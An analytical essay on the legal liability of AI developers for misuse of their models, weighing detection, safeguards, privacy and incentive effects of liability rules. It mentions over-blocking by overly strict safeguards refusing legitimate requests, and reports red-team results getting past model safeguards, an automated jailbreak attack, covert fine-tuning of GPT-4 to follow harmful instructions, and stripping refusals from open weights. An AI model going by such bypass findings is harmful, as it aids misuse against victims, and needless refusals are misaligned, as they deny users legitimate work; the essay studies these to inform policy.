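The boundary is less clear when a user starts an agent. According to Techdirt, the Ninth Circuit held in the summer of 2026 that, under federal hacking law, a person does the "accessing", not the agent. But it can be hard to say which person. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent sends out other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user didn't intend anything unlawful, the developer can point to its product's lawful uses, and the agent can't be sued because it is software.

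Under one proposal, judges would examine the agent's goals, what it could predict, and its safeguards as evidence of fault by the people who designed or used it. This is sensible as long as the court is looking for a human mistake. An agent's pursuit of a goal shows that its developer built it to pursue goals, but not that the developer intended the particular result. This difficulty mostly disappears when misuse is deliberate, because a fraudster who tells an agent to get a pensioner's savings intends that result, even if the agent works out the method.

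### Which comparison fits which misuse

With *fraud scripts*, the words are unlawful because of how the user uses them, since a bank could lawfully make nearly the same call. The developer therefore does not sell fraud, even when its model writes every sentence. It is most like a supplier who keeps serving a dishonest customer, so the questions courts ask about marketplaces apply, mainly what the supplier knew and whether it could stop serving that customer. If the fraudster runs downloaded weights, the model is more like a tool.

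*Sexual images of real people* fit the seller comparison better. The picture can do harm as soon as somebody shares it, and the problem is often clear from the request. The developer's computers make the picture to order, as a tailor makes a suit to a customer's measurements. The product comparison also fits, because the developer could have built the model to refuse. The marketplace comparison fits only sites that host models or display the pictures. If a user works hard to get around serious safeguards, the developer has a better claim to be the maker of an abused tool.

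When a model's output copies a protected work, the right comparison depends largely on where the copied material came from. If a chatbot reproduces memorised lyrics, the developer resembles a shop that stocks the song. If a user uploads a film still and has a service animate it, the service is closer to Cablevision's recorder, because the user supplied the protected material. A request for a named cartoon character is harder to classify, because the user chooses the character but the model produces the drawing.

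Attack code usually does nothing until somebody runs it, and people who defend networks need similar programs to test them. If the user takes the code and runs it elsewhere, the model is a tool and the user commits the wrong. If an agent on the developer's computers carries out the break-in against a target the user has named, the developer is helping throughout the attack, so its position is closer to the supplier's in *Inwood* than to Sony's. If a developer gave out a ready-made attack script, much as NVIDIA allegedly gave out download scripts in *Nazemian*, the script would be the developer's own product.

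## What developers can know about misuse and what they can stop

Whichever comparison a court prefers, it has to find out what misuse the developer could see and what misuse the developer could have prevented. The judges in *Tiffany* knew this about eBay in detail, including the number of keywords in its search software. For AI developers, the public evidence comes mainly from the companies' own reports on misuse and from outside tests of their safeguards.

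### How a developer finds misuse

The developer of a hosted model usually starts with classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a request or an answer is to involve misuse. Developers can also detect images of child abuse with a simpler method called hash matching, in which software computes a digital fingerprint for each picture a user uploads and compares it with the fingerprints of known images. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company sent 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Hash matching accounted for 12,614 of them, and a classifier that looks for previously unknown images accounted for 2,018.

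A match against a catalogue of known material makes the developer nearly certain about a particular account. No such catalogue exists for fraud, because a model can word the same lie differently in every call. A developer looking for fraud therefore has to work with probabilities.

Developers also look at how accounts behave, such as where users connect from, how they pay, and whether many accounts send similar requests at once. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI tied more than 15,000 accounts to one coordinated attempt to "distil" the model behind ChatGPT, or extract its underlying technology (The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026)). This shows that a developer can link a large number of accounts to each other, although OpenAI had a strong incentive to do so because it was the target.

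Human reviewers then read some of what the software flags, as OpenAI's reviewers did with the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account. Developers also get leads from outside the company. Anthropic, for example, gives users an address for reporting safety problems and runs private programmes for people who look for weaknesses in its models.

A full investigation can reveal a great deal about misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian espionage operation that used Claude to build and run its hacking tools. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the operation had targeted, the names of its malicious programs and one operator's nickname. These findings are far more specific than the bank's letter in the pensioner's case. But Anthropic chose the report's cases because they were the most notable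 it had found, so they don't show how much misuse it missed.

The total number of banned accounts doesn't show how much misuse there is either. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months, according to its January 2026 report. The rise could reflect more misuse, more users or stricter enforcement. Connecting from a country that Anthropic doesn't serve is also a ground for a ban, so some of those users may not have misused the models at all. Software almost certainly made most of the decisions, because people would have needed 1.9 million hours to spend ten minutes on each account. About 398,000 users appealed and 42,000 of them won, or roughly one in nine. At least 42,000 bans were therefore mistakes, and the true number is higher because some innocent users will have given up without appealing.

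### What the developer can't see

Some business customers have an agreement that the developer won't keep their requests or the model's answers. Law firms and hospitals have good reasons to want this. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can later check how an account was used. If the small company with the voice assistant had had such an agreement, the developer would have had no records to compare with the bank's letter. It could only have watched the account from then on.

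Developers also can't tell a deployer's customers apart unless the deployer labels its requests by customer. Anthropic says its tools for detecting child abuse images run on its "first-party services", meaning its own products rather than those built by deployers.

Even when a developer can trace misuse to an account, the account's owner may be innocent. Programs access a hosted model with an API key, which works much like a password. Anthropic found that a group of extortionists had stolen such keys from one of their victims, and that an attacker used one key for about three weeks to target other organisations, including a French retail chain. Closing the account would have stopped those requests, but it would also have cut off the company whose key was stolen.

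Misusers can also spread their work over several accounts so that none looks suspicious. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such operations seldom stay on one platform and sometimes use more than one company's model. One developer may then see only some translation, and another only a batch of polite emails. Part of the work may not involve AI. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a fake research centre in Latin America that Russian operatives ran with ChatGPT's help. Local employees produced much of what it published, apparently without knowing who they worked for.

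The user's purpose is often the hardest thing to establish. One attacker in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies the attacker had broken into and extorted. A developer watching that account would have seen someone looking for flaws, as an honest security researcher does. The law firm Mishcon de Reya concludes in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that an attacker's apparent sophistication no longer reliably shows how dangerous they are.

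### The arithmetic of rare misuse

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has 10 million accounts and 1,000 of them belong to misusers. A classifier that catches 90% of the misusers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else would flag 900 misusers and about 50,000 other users.

| | Accounts | Flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|
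| Misusers | 1,000 | 900 |
| Honest users | 9,999,000 | 49,995 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 50,895 |

Only 900 of the roughly 50,900 flagged accounts, or 1.8%, belong to misusers. Reviewing every flagged account for ten minutes would take about 8,500 hours, so the developer would need more than 200 full-time reviewers to finish within a week. If it banned all the flagged accounts without review, it would cut off 55 honest users for each misuser.

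In general, let *p* be the share of accounts that belong to misusers, *c* the share of misusers that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of honest accounts that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are correct is then

*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When misusers are very rare, the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Catching every misuser would raise that share only from 1.8% to 2%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.05% would raise it to 15%.

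The result also depends on how common misuse is on the service. If 1 account in 100 were misusing it, as might be true of an image editor that has become known for undressing strangers, about 65% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. The developer of such a tool learns far more from a flag than the developer of a general chatbot does, even if both use the same classifier.

### Whether a flag is specific knowledge

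A flag identifies a particular account, which Tiffany's test purchases did not do. But specific knowledge also requires some reason to believe that the account is doing wrong, and a 1.8% chance is a weak reason. The flag is more like the five-piece presumption that Tiffany proposed and the judge rejected. Wilful blindness would also be hard to prove, because the company would have to have suspected a user who was 98% likely to be innocent.

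The victim could respond by citing *Luxottica*, in which the court expected a mall's owners to take a quick look round the booths after a warning. At $50 an hour, all 8,500 hours of review would cost the developer about $425,000, or $470 for each misuser it found. That is cheap if a typical misuser goes on to steal $50,000. However, this is an argument that the developer was careless, not that it knew. A court that treated every unread flag as specific knowledge would in effect be applying a negligence rule.

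The flag becomes much more useful once somebody complains. Suppose the developer concludes from the bank's letter alone that there is a 50% chance that the account named in it is committing fraud. The classifier flags 90% of misusers and 0.5% of honest users, so it is 180 times as likely to flag a misuser. If the classifier and the letter rest on separate evidence, a flag on the account raises the chance of fraud to more than 99%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 9%. Looking up one account takes minutes, so a developer that receives a credible complaint has little excuse for not checking.

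Once a reviewer recognises a fraud, the company has specific knowledge of it, but by then it may be too late. Johnson (2026), *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports an account by an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike of an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. An AI agent, given only rudimentary instructions, found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. Only automatic safeguards can help the first victim of an attack that fast.

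### What safeguards achieve

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, lists five practices for developers: removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model further to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, restricting who can use it, and testing it before release. Testing shows developers which of the other safeguards a model needs, but doesn't stop anybody by itself.

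A model can refuse a request without the developer knowing who the user is, but some refusals are easier to get around than others. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since 2023. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarised AISI's first two years of results in December 2025. Safeguards were improving, but testers could still get past them in every system they tried, and protection varied from company to company. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated attack that works even against the best-defended systems.

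Differences between companies' safeguards may matter more in court than the fact that no safeguard is perfect. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost varied more than a hundredfold. Two models withstood every attack, and all the weaknesses in the other two were of known kinds that competitors already defend against. These findings would be strong evidence for a victim who had to prove negligence, because they identify precautions that were available and in use. But FAR.AI did not test for fraud, and a model that reliably refuses to discuss nerve agents may still make scam calls to pensioners.

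Bans are less reliable, because a banned user can open another account. Identity checks make that harder. Since April 2026, Anthropic has asked some users for a live selfie and a passport or other government document. A spokesperson said this happened in "a small number of cases" where users' activity looked fraudulent or abusive (Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026)). Weaker checks, such as blocking users by country, are easier to evade. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reports that the banned users had hidden their location. Checking a customer's passport also doesn't help if someone else later steals the customer's API key.

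The best figures on removing dangerous training material come from the Chinese company Moonshot, which removed such material before releasing its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in autumn 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the material left in solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

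The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. This is probably because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Removing material may work better where dangerous knowledge overlaps less with other knowledge. Hackers could also use DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test.

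Attackers have alternatives, which limits every developer's control over misuse. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Johnson, the centre attributed the attacks' speed and low cost to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to hosted models without permission. A developer can look for resold access to its own models, because the requests still reach its computers, but it can do nothing about an attacker who has switched to another developer's open model.

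A developer that hosts its own model can delay attackers who need the newest abilities. AISI found that two recent open-weight models had about the same hacking skills as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. A delay of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems, but a safeguard on one company's model can't keep an ability from criminals for long.

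The British agency also found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. So the targeted organisations could often have stopped these attacks more easily than any AI developer. The developer's precautions matter more for people like the pensioner, who have no security department.

### Hosted and open-weight models compared

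| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous training material | Possible before release | Possible before release, but others can train the model on such material later |
| Refusals | The developer can strengthen them at any time | Others can remove them after release |
| Monitoring | The developer sees requests, with the gaps described above | The developer sees nothing |
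| Bans and identity checks | Possible, though some users return or use someone else's access | Impossible once people have the files |
| A newly found weakness | The developer can fix it for everyone at once | The developer can publish a safer version, but old copies still work |
| Modification by others | The developer can decide what to allow and test the result | The developer may never learn of it |

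Modification is a problem for hosted models too, because some developers let customers fine-tune models on their own data. Williams and colleagues describe research in which fine-tuning on harmless data unintentionally weakened a model's safety training. Other researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to covertly train GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions. A developer that offers fine-tuning can limit it, test the modified model, or run a separate classifier that the customer can't change. Such a developer would find it hard to argue that the modification was beyond its control.

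With open weights, anyone can modify the model without asking. Williams and colleagues report that Hugging Face alone hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Modification can make a model more capable, often for less than 1% of the original training cost. Williams and colleagues think the original developer probably couldn't predict or address every risk from later changes. A company that modifies an open model may be better able to find and fix the dangers it created, since it has the files and knows what it changed.

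That supports placing responsibility on the person who removed the safeguards, but the original developer's choices still matter. The developer decides what goes into the training data and whether to publish the weights. It is unclear how often later changes lead to real harm. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases, perhaps because it is difficult to prove that a modification caused a particular harm.

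### The privacy cost

Most of the people a developer watches have done nothing wrong. In the invented example, more than 98% of the accounts that reviewers open belong to honest users, who may have asked about an illness, a divorce or a problem at work. If a voice assistant makes phone calls, the developer would also be listening to the people who answer, who never agreed to the developer's terms.

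The records create risks because hackers can steal them and governments can demand them. Anthropic's policy is to process law enforcement requests, including those for the content of conversations, under the applicable law. Identity checks add passports and photographs of faces to what the company holds. They also end anonymity for people with good reasons to want it, such as someone asking how to leave a violent husband or an employee considering reporting an employer. Some of these people won't ask their questions if they expect a stranger to read them.

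A developer can considerably reduce the intrusion on users' privacy. It can check each request with a classifier and immediately delete those that look harmless, and it can show reviewers only the passage that was flagged instead of the whole account. It can ask for identity documents only for riskier features, such as imitating a particular person's voice. Refusing requests and removing material from the training data require no surveillance. Grok, for instance, could have refused to undress strangers in photos without keeping any user's history.

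The conflict is sharper for fraud and for misuse spread over many accounts, because the developer can recognise these only by storing conversations and comparing them. The more a legal rule depends on what the developer knew, the more useful these records are to victims. A rule requiring developers to keep everything would help some defrauded pensioners, but it would also mean storing the conversations of millions of people who have nothing to do with fraud. Keeping flagged conversations for a limited time and deleting the rest would be more proportionate, although there would then be no record to check when a victim complains about a call that no classifier had flagged.

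### Evidence that would settle the question

The companies' figures include only the misuse they caught. To learn how much they could prevent, you also need to know how much they missed, and reading a random sample of accounts is a poor way to find out. In the invented example, the classifier misses 100 misusers among nearly 10 million unflagged accounts, so reviewers would have to read about 100,000 of those accounts to find one misuser.

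A better method resembles Tiffany's test purchases. Independent testers would open accounts, with permission, and attempt agreed kinds of misuse both in the developer's own app and through its deployers. They would count the attempts the safeguards blocked and measure how long each account stayed open. Other testers would make lawful requests that look suspicious, such as for a real bank's fraud warning, to see how often the safeguards interfered. The results would depend on what the testers thought to try. A November 2026 AISI case study showed that the choice of attacks can make evaluations of monitoring systems misleading.

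Such tests measure the safeguards rather than the harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that some developers and outside researchers have begun to explore how to estimate the remaining risk from test results. For fraud, developers could measure the harm more directly by introducing a new filter in stages, choosing at random which deployers get it first, and comparing how many confirmed frauds follow in each group. Banks would have to record the time of each fraudulent call and the number it came from, so that developers could match it with their own records. Total fraud reported to banks would also matter, because a filter might drive criminals to another model without reducing fraud overall.

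A useful test of an open-weight model has to take place before release. Testers would receive the weights and a fixed budget, try to restore the capabilities the developer had removed, and compare the result with models already available for download. If the new model added little, withholding it would not prevent much misuse. If it added a great deal and its safeguards could be removed cheaply, the developer could not later claim that it had no way of knowing the risk.

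A court deciding one victim's claim needs less than this. If the developer kept the requests used to make the call to the pensioner, experts could test whether any filter that the developer or its competitors had at the time would have stopped the call. If the developer kept nothing, the judge would have to decide which side should lose for lack of proof.

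## What each rule would lead developers to do

When a court rules on a past loss, other developers learn what they might have to pay for a future one, and they will choose their safeguards partly on that basis. Economists have long studied how employers, internet providers and online platforms make the same choice, and much of their reasoning applies to AI.

### Why economists look past the wrongdoer

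If courts could always find fraudsters and make them pay, there would be little reason to hold anyone else liable. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that wrongdoers who can't pay in full take too many risks and too little care. A person who owns $30,000 and faces liability of $100,000 behaves as if he faced only $30,000, because he can't lose more than he has. One remedy Shavell considers is to make somebody else liable as well, which reduces the risk if that party has assets and can control what the wrongdoer does.

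Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, studied people such as accountants and lawyers, who can disrupt a client's misconduct by refusing to cooperate. He argued that making them liable is sensible if punishing the wrongdoer directly works badly and the gatekeeper has too little reason to step in otherwise. The gatekeeper must also be able to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost and reliably stop it by refusing to help. Anonymous fraud committed with AI models easily meets the first condition, because the fraudster is hard to punish. It is more doubtful that AI developers could reliably stop the fraud by refusing to help, since a fraudster who loses access to one voice model can download another, while a company that needs audited accounts has to find an auditor who will sign them.

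Lichtman and Eric Posner applied similar reasoning to internet providers whose subscribers spread computer viruses. They started with a delivery driver who is easy to find and can pay for any accident. He and his employer can agree by contract who inspects the van and who bears the risk, so it hardly matters which of them the law holds liable. But if the driver can't pay, or the two can't bargain, there are two reasons to hold the employer liable. The employer may be able to make the driver more careful. Even if it can't, paying for accidents raises the price of deliveries, so fewer deliveries will be made.

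Lichtman and Posner based their argument for holding internet providers liable on the providers' control. They doubted that reducing the number of subscribers was a good enough reason by itself, because a new subscriber may spread a virus but may equally buy from online shops or help write free software. A provider that pays for the harm but gets no credit for these benefits will charge too much. In a 2003 article on copyright, Lichtman and William Landes had raised a related concern, that liability for the supplier of a copying tool also burdens the tool's lawful users.

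### A model of platform liability

Hua and Spier (2024) model these ideas mathematically in *Holding Platforms Liable*. A platform serves both safe and harmful businesses. It sets a price and decides how much to spend on finding and blocking the harmful ones. Platform liability is unnecessary if the harmful businesses can pay for all the harm they do. If they can't, the platform has too little reason to block them, because they are paying customers.

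Suppose, with invented figures, that a harmful account pays a developer $100 a year and has a 10% chance of causing a $50,000 loss, so the expected harm is $5,000. Without liability, the developer loses $100 by closing the account. If it must pay the whole loss, closing the account saves it $4,900 on average.

More surprisingly, Hua and Spier find that the best award can be less than the full harm. In their model, the harmful business also gets some benefit from the platform, which counts as a benefit to society but not to the platform. Let *d* be the harm, *θ* the chance that a harmful account causes it, and *a* and *b* what the account is worth to a safe and a harmful customer. If the wrongdoer can pay nothing, safe accounts do no harm and the price equals *a*, the best award is

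*d* − (*b* − *a*)/*θ*

If the account is worth $100 to a safe customer and $1,100 to a harmful one, the award comes to $40,000. A higher award would make the platform spend too much on detection.

Counting the harmful customer's gain is reasonable when he runs a real business badly. It makes little sense for a fraudster, whose gain is other people's money. If his gain doesn't count, closing the account is worth the full $5,000 to society, and the award should be $51,000, slightly more than the harm, to make up for the developer's lost fee.

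A platform can also drive harmful customers away by raising its price, so liability can help even if detection doesn't work at all, as Hua and Spier show. But this works only if harmful customers are willing to pay less than safe ones. A fraudster can probably afford to pay more for a convincing voice than a dental surgery can, so a higher price would drive out the surgery first. The case for liability for fraud therefore depends mainly on detection and refusal.

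The model supports more liability for AI developers than for shopping sites, because shoppers who fear fakes pay less or stay away, whereas the pensioner is a bystander. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (2025) also argues for liability partly because platforms can harm people outside their networks, and because AI is increasingly able to do the monitoring.

Other economic models give less support for liability. *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo, 2023) finds that a platform's liability can reduce sellers' spending on safety and may leave consumers better or worse off. This finding has little bearing on fraudsters, because they have no safety spending to reduce. It could apply to deployers, who might check their customers less carefully if the developer had to pay for the harm.

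### One developer and four levels of safeguards

An invented example shows how the rules differ. A developer can choose among four levels of safeguards against fraud. All figures are in millions of dollars a year.

| Safeguards | Cost | Harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Strong | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| Extreme | 60 | 10 | 70 |

Strong safeguards are best for society because they have the lowest combined total of harm and safeguard costs. Extreme safeguards prevent another $10 million of harm but cost another $35 million, much of it from blocking legitimate calls.

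Under the intent rule, the developer owes nothing as long as it doesn't encourage fraud. Its only cost would be safeguards, so it spends nothing on them.

A developer that must pay for all the harm regardless of fault bears society's total cost itself, so it chooses strong safeguards. It makes the same choice if courts require reasonable care and define that as strong safeguards. It then pays $25 million for the safeguards and owes the remaining victims nothing, whereas with basic safeguards it would pay $10 million for the safeguards and $50 million in damages.

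Suppose that under the notice rule, victims and banks send notices in time to prevent 20% of the harm, and acting on them costs the developer $2 million. The developer acts, because ignoring the notices would cost $20 million in damages. It has no reason to prevent the other $80 million in harm, so the remaining harm and the cost of acting on notices total $82 million. Notices would have to prevent 57% of the harm for this rule to do as well as strong safeguards. That is unlikely for fraud, since many victims don't know anyone used AI.

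The same difficulty weakens strict liability. Suppose victims claim for only 40% of the harm. Basic safeguards now cost the developer $30 million, including $20 million in damages, and strong ones cost $33 million, including $8 million in damages, so it chooses basic safeguards. Under a duty of care, it still chooses strong ones, because they cost $25 million and end its liability. A court could correct strict liability by awarding each claimant 2.5 times her loss, but American courts usually reserve extra damages for outrageous conduct.

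This advantage of the duty of care depends on a careless developer paying for all the harm people claim for, which real courts may not require. In a negligence case, the victim has to show that better safeguards would have prevented her harm. Strong safeguards would have prevented only $30 million of the $50 million in harm that remains with basic ones. If victims claim for 40% of that $30 million, the developer owes $12 million, which brings the total cost of choosing basic safeguards to $22 million. Strong safeguards cost $25 million, so the developer chooses basic ones, just as it would under strict liability. The two rules differ less when courts are stricter about causation.

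Strict liability can also make developers too cautious. Suppose that honest users bear $10 million of the cost of strong safeguards and $45 million of the cost of extreme ones, through refused requests and blocked calls, and that the developer pays the remaining $15 million in either case. Under strict liability, the developer chooses extreme safeguards because they reduce its bill from $35 million to $25 million, even though they raise society's total cost from $45 million to $70 million. Under a duty of care that requires strong safeguards, it pays $15 million either way and has no reason to prefer one level to the other. But even a slight fear that a jury might demand more than strong safeguards would lead it to choose extreme ones.

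| Rule and circumstances | Developer's choice | Developer pays | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | None | 0 | 100 |
| Notice, covering 20% of harm | Acts on notices only | 2 | 82 |
| Strict liability, all victims claim | Strong | 45 | 45 |
| Duty of care, all victims claim | Strong | 25 | 45 |
| Strict liability, 40% of harm claimed | Basic | 30 | 60 |
| Duty of care, 40% of harm claimed, no strict proof of causation | Strong | 25 | 45 |
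| Strict liability, users bear part of the cost | Extreme | 25 | 70 |

### What the example leaves out

Developers have reasons besides the law to care about misuse, but the example assumes they don't. Anthropic banned millions of accounts in the first half of 2026, when courts had hardly begun to hold developers liable. Suppose that lost customers and bad publicity already cost a developer 40 cents for each dollar of harm. It would then buy basic safeguards under any of the rules. Liability could at most move it from basic to strong safeguards, which would save society $15 million, rather than the $55 million saved by going from no safeguards to strong ones.

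Companies may also police misuse together. Technology Liberation Front (2012) summarises a reply arguing that Lichtman and Posner overlooked the informal rules internet providers use to punish networks that spread malicious software. Those providers depend on one another to carry their traffic, so they can put pressure on a careless network. AI developers can share information about attackers, but they have no comparable way to put pressure on a competitor that does nothing about misuse.

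These figures also leave out the possibility that fraudsters move to another model. If half the harm that safeguards prevent reappears elsewhere, the total for society is $85 million with either basic or strong safeguards. If more than half reappears, basic safeguards are better. A developer that pays only for harm done with its own model would still choose strong safeguards. These results illustrate Kraakman's condition about reliable prevention, which matters most for abilities that open-weight models already have.

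The example also leaves out the benefits of honest use to people other than the user, the cost of lawsuits, and mistakes by judges. It treats the number of users as fixed, although strict liability would raise the price of a risky service and reduce how many people use it.

### Not looking

A rule based on knowledge can discourage developers from finding out about misuse. Suppose that, under the notice rule, a developer could buy a detection system for $3 million that would identify accounts responsible for $30 million of harm. Once it knew about those accounts, it would have to close them, which would cost another $1 million. Society would gain $26 million, but the developer would lose $4 million because it owed nothing for accounts it didn't know about. Under strict liability with full claims, the developer would gain the $26 million itself.

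A company can even arrange its business so that it has no control. Lichtman and Posner mention taxi firms that make each cab a separate company, and they urge courts to be sceptical of firms that give up control in this way. Hua and Spier cite similar work on organisations that use subcontractors to avoid liability for what their workers do.

Courts would find it harder in AI to judge whether a company gave up evidence or control to avoid liability, because these choices often have good reasons. A developer that promises not to keep a hospital's requests protects patients but also gives up evidence of misuse. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up all control over the model but lets researchers study it. A court could reasonably ask whether the company would have made the same choice if it faced no liability.

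The law can also reduce the penalty for looking. In 1997, Jennifer Arlen and Kraakman compared several ways to do this for companies whose employees commit crimes. One is to stop plaintiffs from using a company's own investigations against it. Another is to adjust the penalty so that a company that looks doesn't expect to pay more than one that doesn't. They also considered combining a duty to monitor with some liability for the harm that remains. The EU's protection for hosting companies that search voluntarily resembles the first approach.

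There is little evidence that AI developers avoid looking for misuse. Anthropic kept monitoring its users even after the publishers in *Concord* had cited its guardrails in their case against it. Large developers have other reasons to monitor, including protecting their reputations and stopping competitors from copying their models. The incentive not to look probably matters more for a small image generator whose customers come for the content it would have to block.

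### Blocking lawful use

A developer that pays for misuse but receives little of the value of honest use will turn away too many people. Suppose an account earns the developer $20 a year and is worth $500 to an honest user, while a misuser's account causes $20,000 of harm on average. In the monitoring example, a flagged account had a 1.8% chance of belonging to a misuser, so its expected harm is $360. Keeping the account open is better for society because its $500 value to an honest user exceeds that harm, but a strictly liable developer would close it because it earns only $20 from the account.

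Lichtman and Posner answered this objection in several ways. A provider can charge risky customers more instead of excluding them. Viruses also drive people off the internet, and less selectively than a provider that picks out its riskiest subscribers. If subscribers bring benefits to others, the government should subsidise access rather than excuse providers from taking care. Restaurants, for example, must follow the health code even though they bring customers to neighbouring shops.

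These answers are only partly convincing for AI. An honest user might pay $400 to keep a flagged account, but so would a fraudster. A subsidy could work in theory, but a legislature would have to enact it, while judges can impose liability on their own. Developers might well end up with the liability and no subsidy.

In Hua and Spier's model, a platform that sometimes blocks safe businesses by mistake spends less on detection, because it loses their fees. They conclude that the best level of liability is then the same or higher. This holds if honest customers bring in enough revenue to make the developer careful, so it applies better to a business paying thousands of dollars a month than to someone with a free chatbot account.

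The most detailed evidence on over-blocking comes from copyright. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) found that a surprising number of removal notices, from both people and software, were of questionable validity. TorrentFreak reported the share as 28% (*28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*). Some notices concerned sites that no longer existed, and others had the wrong format or ignored a possible right to use the work. Karaganis told TorrentFreak that human senders were "even worse on average" than automated ones, but that automation had produced so many notices that people could no longer check them properly.

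In a later summary, Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017) say that the problems with automated notices were mostly in identifying the work, while notices from smaller copyright owners more often rested on a doubtful legal claim. Requiring more detail on the form could help with the identification problems but wouldn't make a doubtful claim valid.

The 28% is the share of notices that were questionable, not the share of lawful material that was removed. A questionable notice may still be correct, a notice about a dead site does no harm, and a service can refuse to act. Critics, including Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection*, also point out that the sample consisted mainly of notices to Google. As its title suggests, that paper objects to the funding too. The figure is therefore good evidence that a notice system attracts many careless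 complaints, but weak evidence of how much lawful material other services remove.

Only part of this applies to AI. Copyright owners can scan public websites and send notices in bulk, but outsiders can't scan private conversations with a model. A bank reporting a fraudulent call would usually have a customer's complaint and perhaps a recording. AI developers would probably receive far fewer notices, and a larger share would probably be valid. But a mistake could do more harm, since a wrongly suspended user may lose a tool needed for work, not just one web page. The closest figure for AI is the share of successful appeals against Anthropic's bans, but the company's software, not a complaint, probably prompted most of those bans.

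In *Cox*, the federal government warned that holding internet providers liable would lead them to disconnect subscribers needlessly. In its May 2025 brief, quoted in *Sony tells SCOTUS that people accused of piracy aren't "innocent grandmothers"*, the government said that notices of past infringement would expose providers to "potential liability for all acts of copyright infringement committed by particular subscribers". Industry groups agreed, calling the appeals court's approach "unworkable and chaotic", according to Broadband Breakfast's *SCOTUS Told Fourth Circuit Ruling Could Cut Off Families From Internet*.

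These predictions came from a government and an industry that wanted Cox to win. Cox's own record is evidence against them, because it disconnected hardly anyone for infringement even though lower courts already held businesses liable for knowingly helping infringers. Companies don't overreact to a liability they think unlikely. A billion-dollar verdict might have changed that, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling on liability before the verdict's effect became clear.

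The warning is weaker for AI in any case. A developer can refuse individual requests, so over-blocking would more often mean extra refusals than disconnections. Refusals are harder to measure, because a nurse who can't get an answer about an overdose will probably look elsewhere rather than appeal.

### Leaving the market and withholding weights

Sometimes the cheapest way to avoid liability is to stop offering the service. In 2018 Congress weakened Section 230's protection for websites that facilitate prostitution or sex trafficking, and Craigslist closed its American personal ads. Most people were presumably using them lawfully, but the ads were free, so Craigslist gave up little revenue.

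Amazon reacted differently when its risk of liability rose. It kept hosting outside merchants, who bring in a great deal of money. In August 2021, a few months after the second California court ruled against it, Amazon announced that it would itself pay injury and damage claims of up to $1,000 over those merchants' goods. It also required larger merchants to carry liability insurance. Two companies can't establish a pattern, and Amazon may have had other reasons, but both reactions fit the theory's prediction that a business will drop a risky service if it earns little and adapt it if it earns a lot.

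AI developers would probably do the same, and xAI has already said it would suspend features in Minnesota. A hosted voice model that earns hundreds of millions of dollars would stay on sale with more checks, while a free research version might disappear.

Strict liability would discourage the release of open-weight models the most, because the developer receives so little of their value. Suppose that publishing a model's weights is worth $5 million to its developer and $200 million to everyone else, and adds $40 million in harm from misuse. Society gains $165 million from publication, but a strictly liable developer would lose $35 million and keep the weights private. If the added harm were $300 million, the developer should keep the weights private, and strict liability would lead it to do so. Under the intent rule or the notice rule, it would publish in both cases.

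In principle, a court applying a duty of care could distinguish the two cases by weighing the benefits to everyone against the added harm. In practice, the judge or jury would have to estimate the value of thousands of uses that nobody has recorded. The developer would have to guess the answer before publication, when it is even harder to know.

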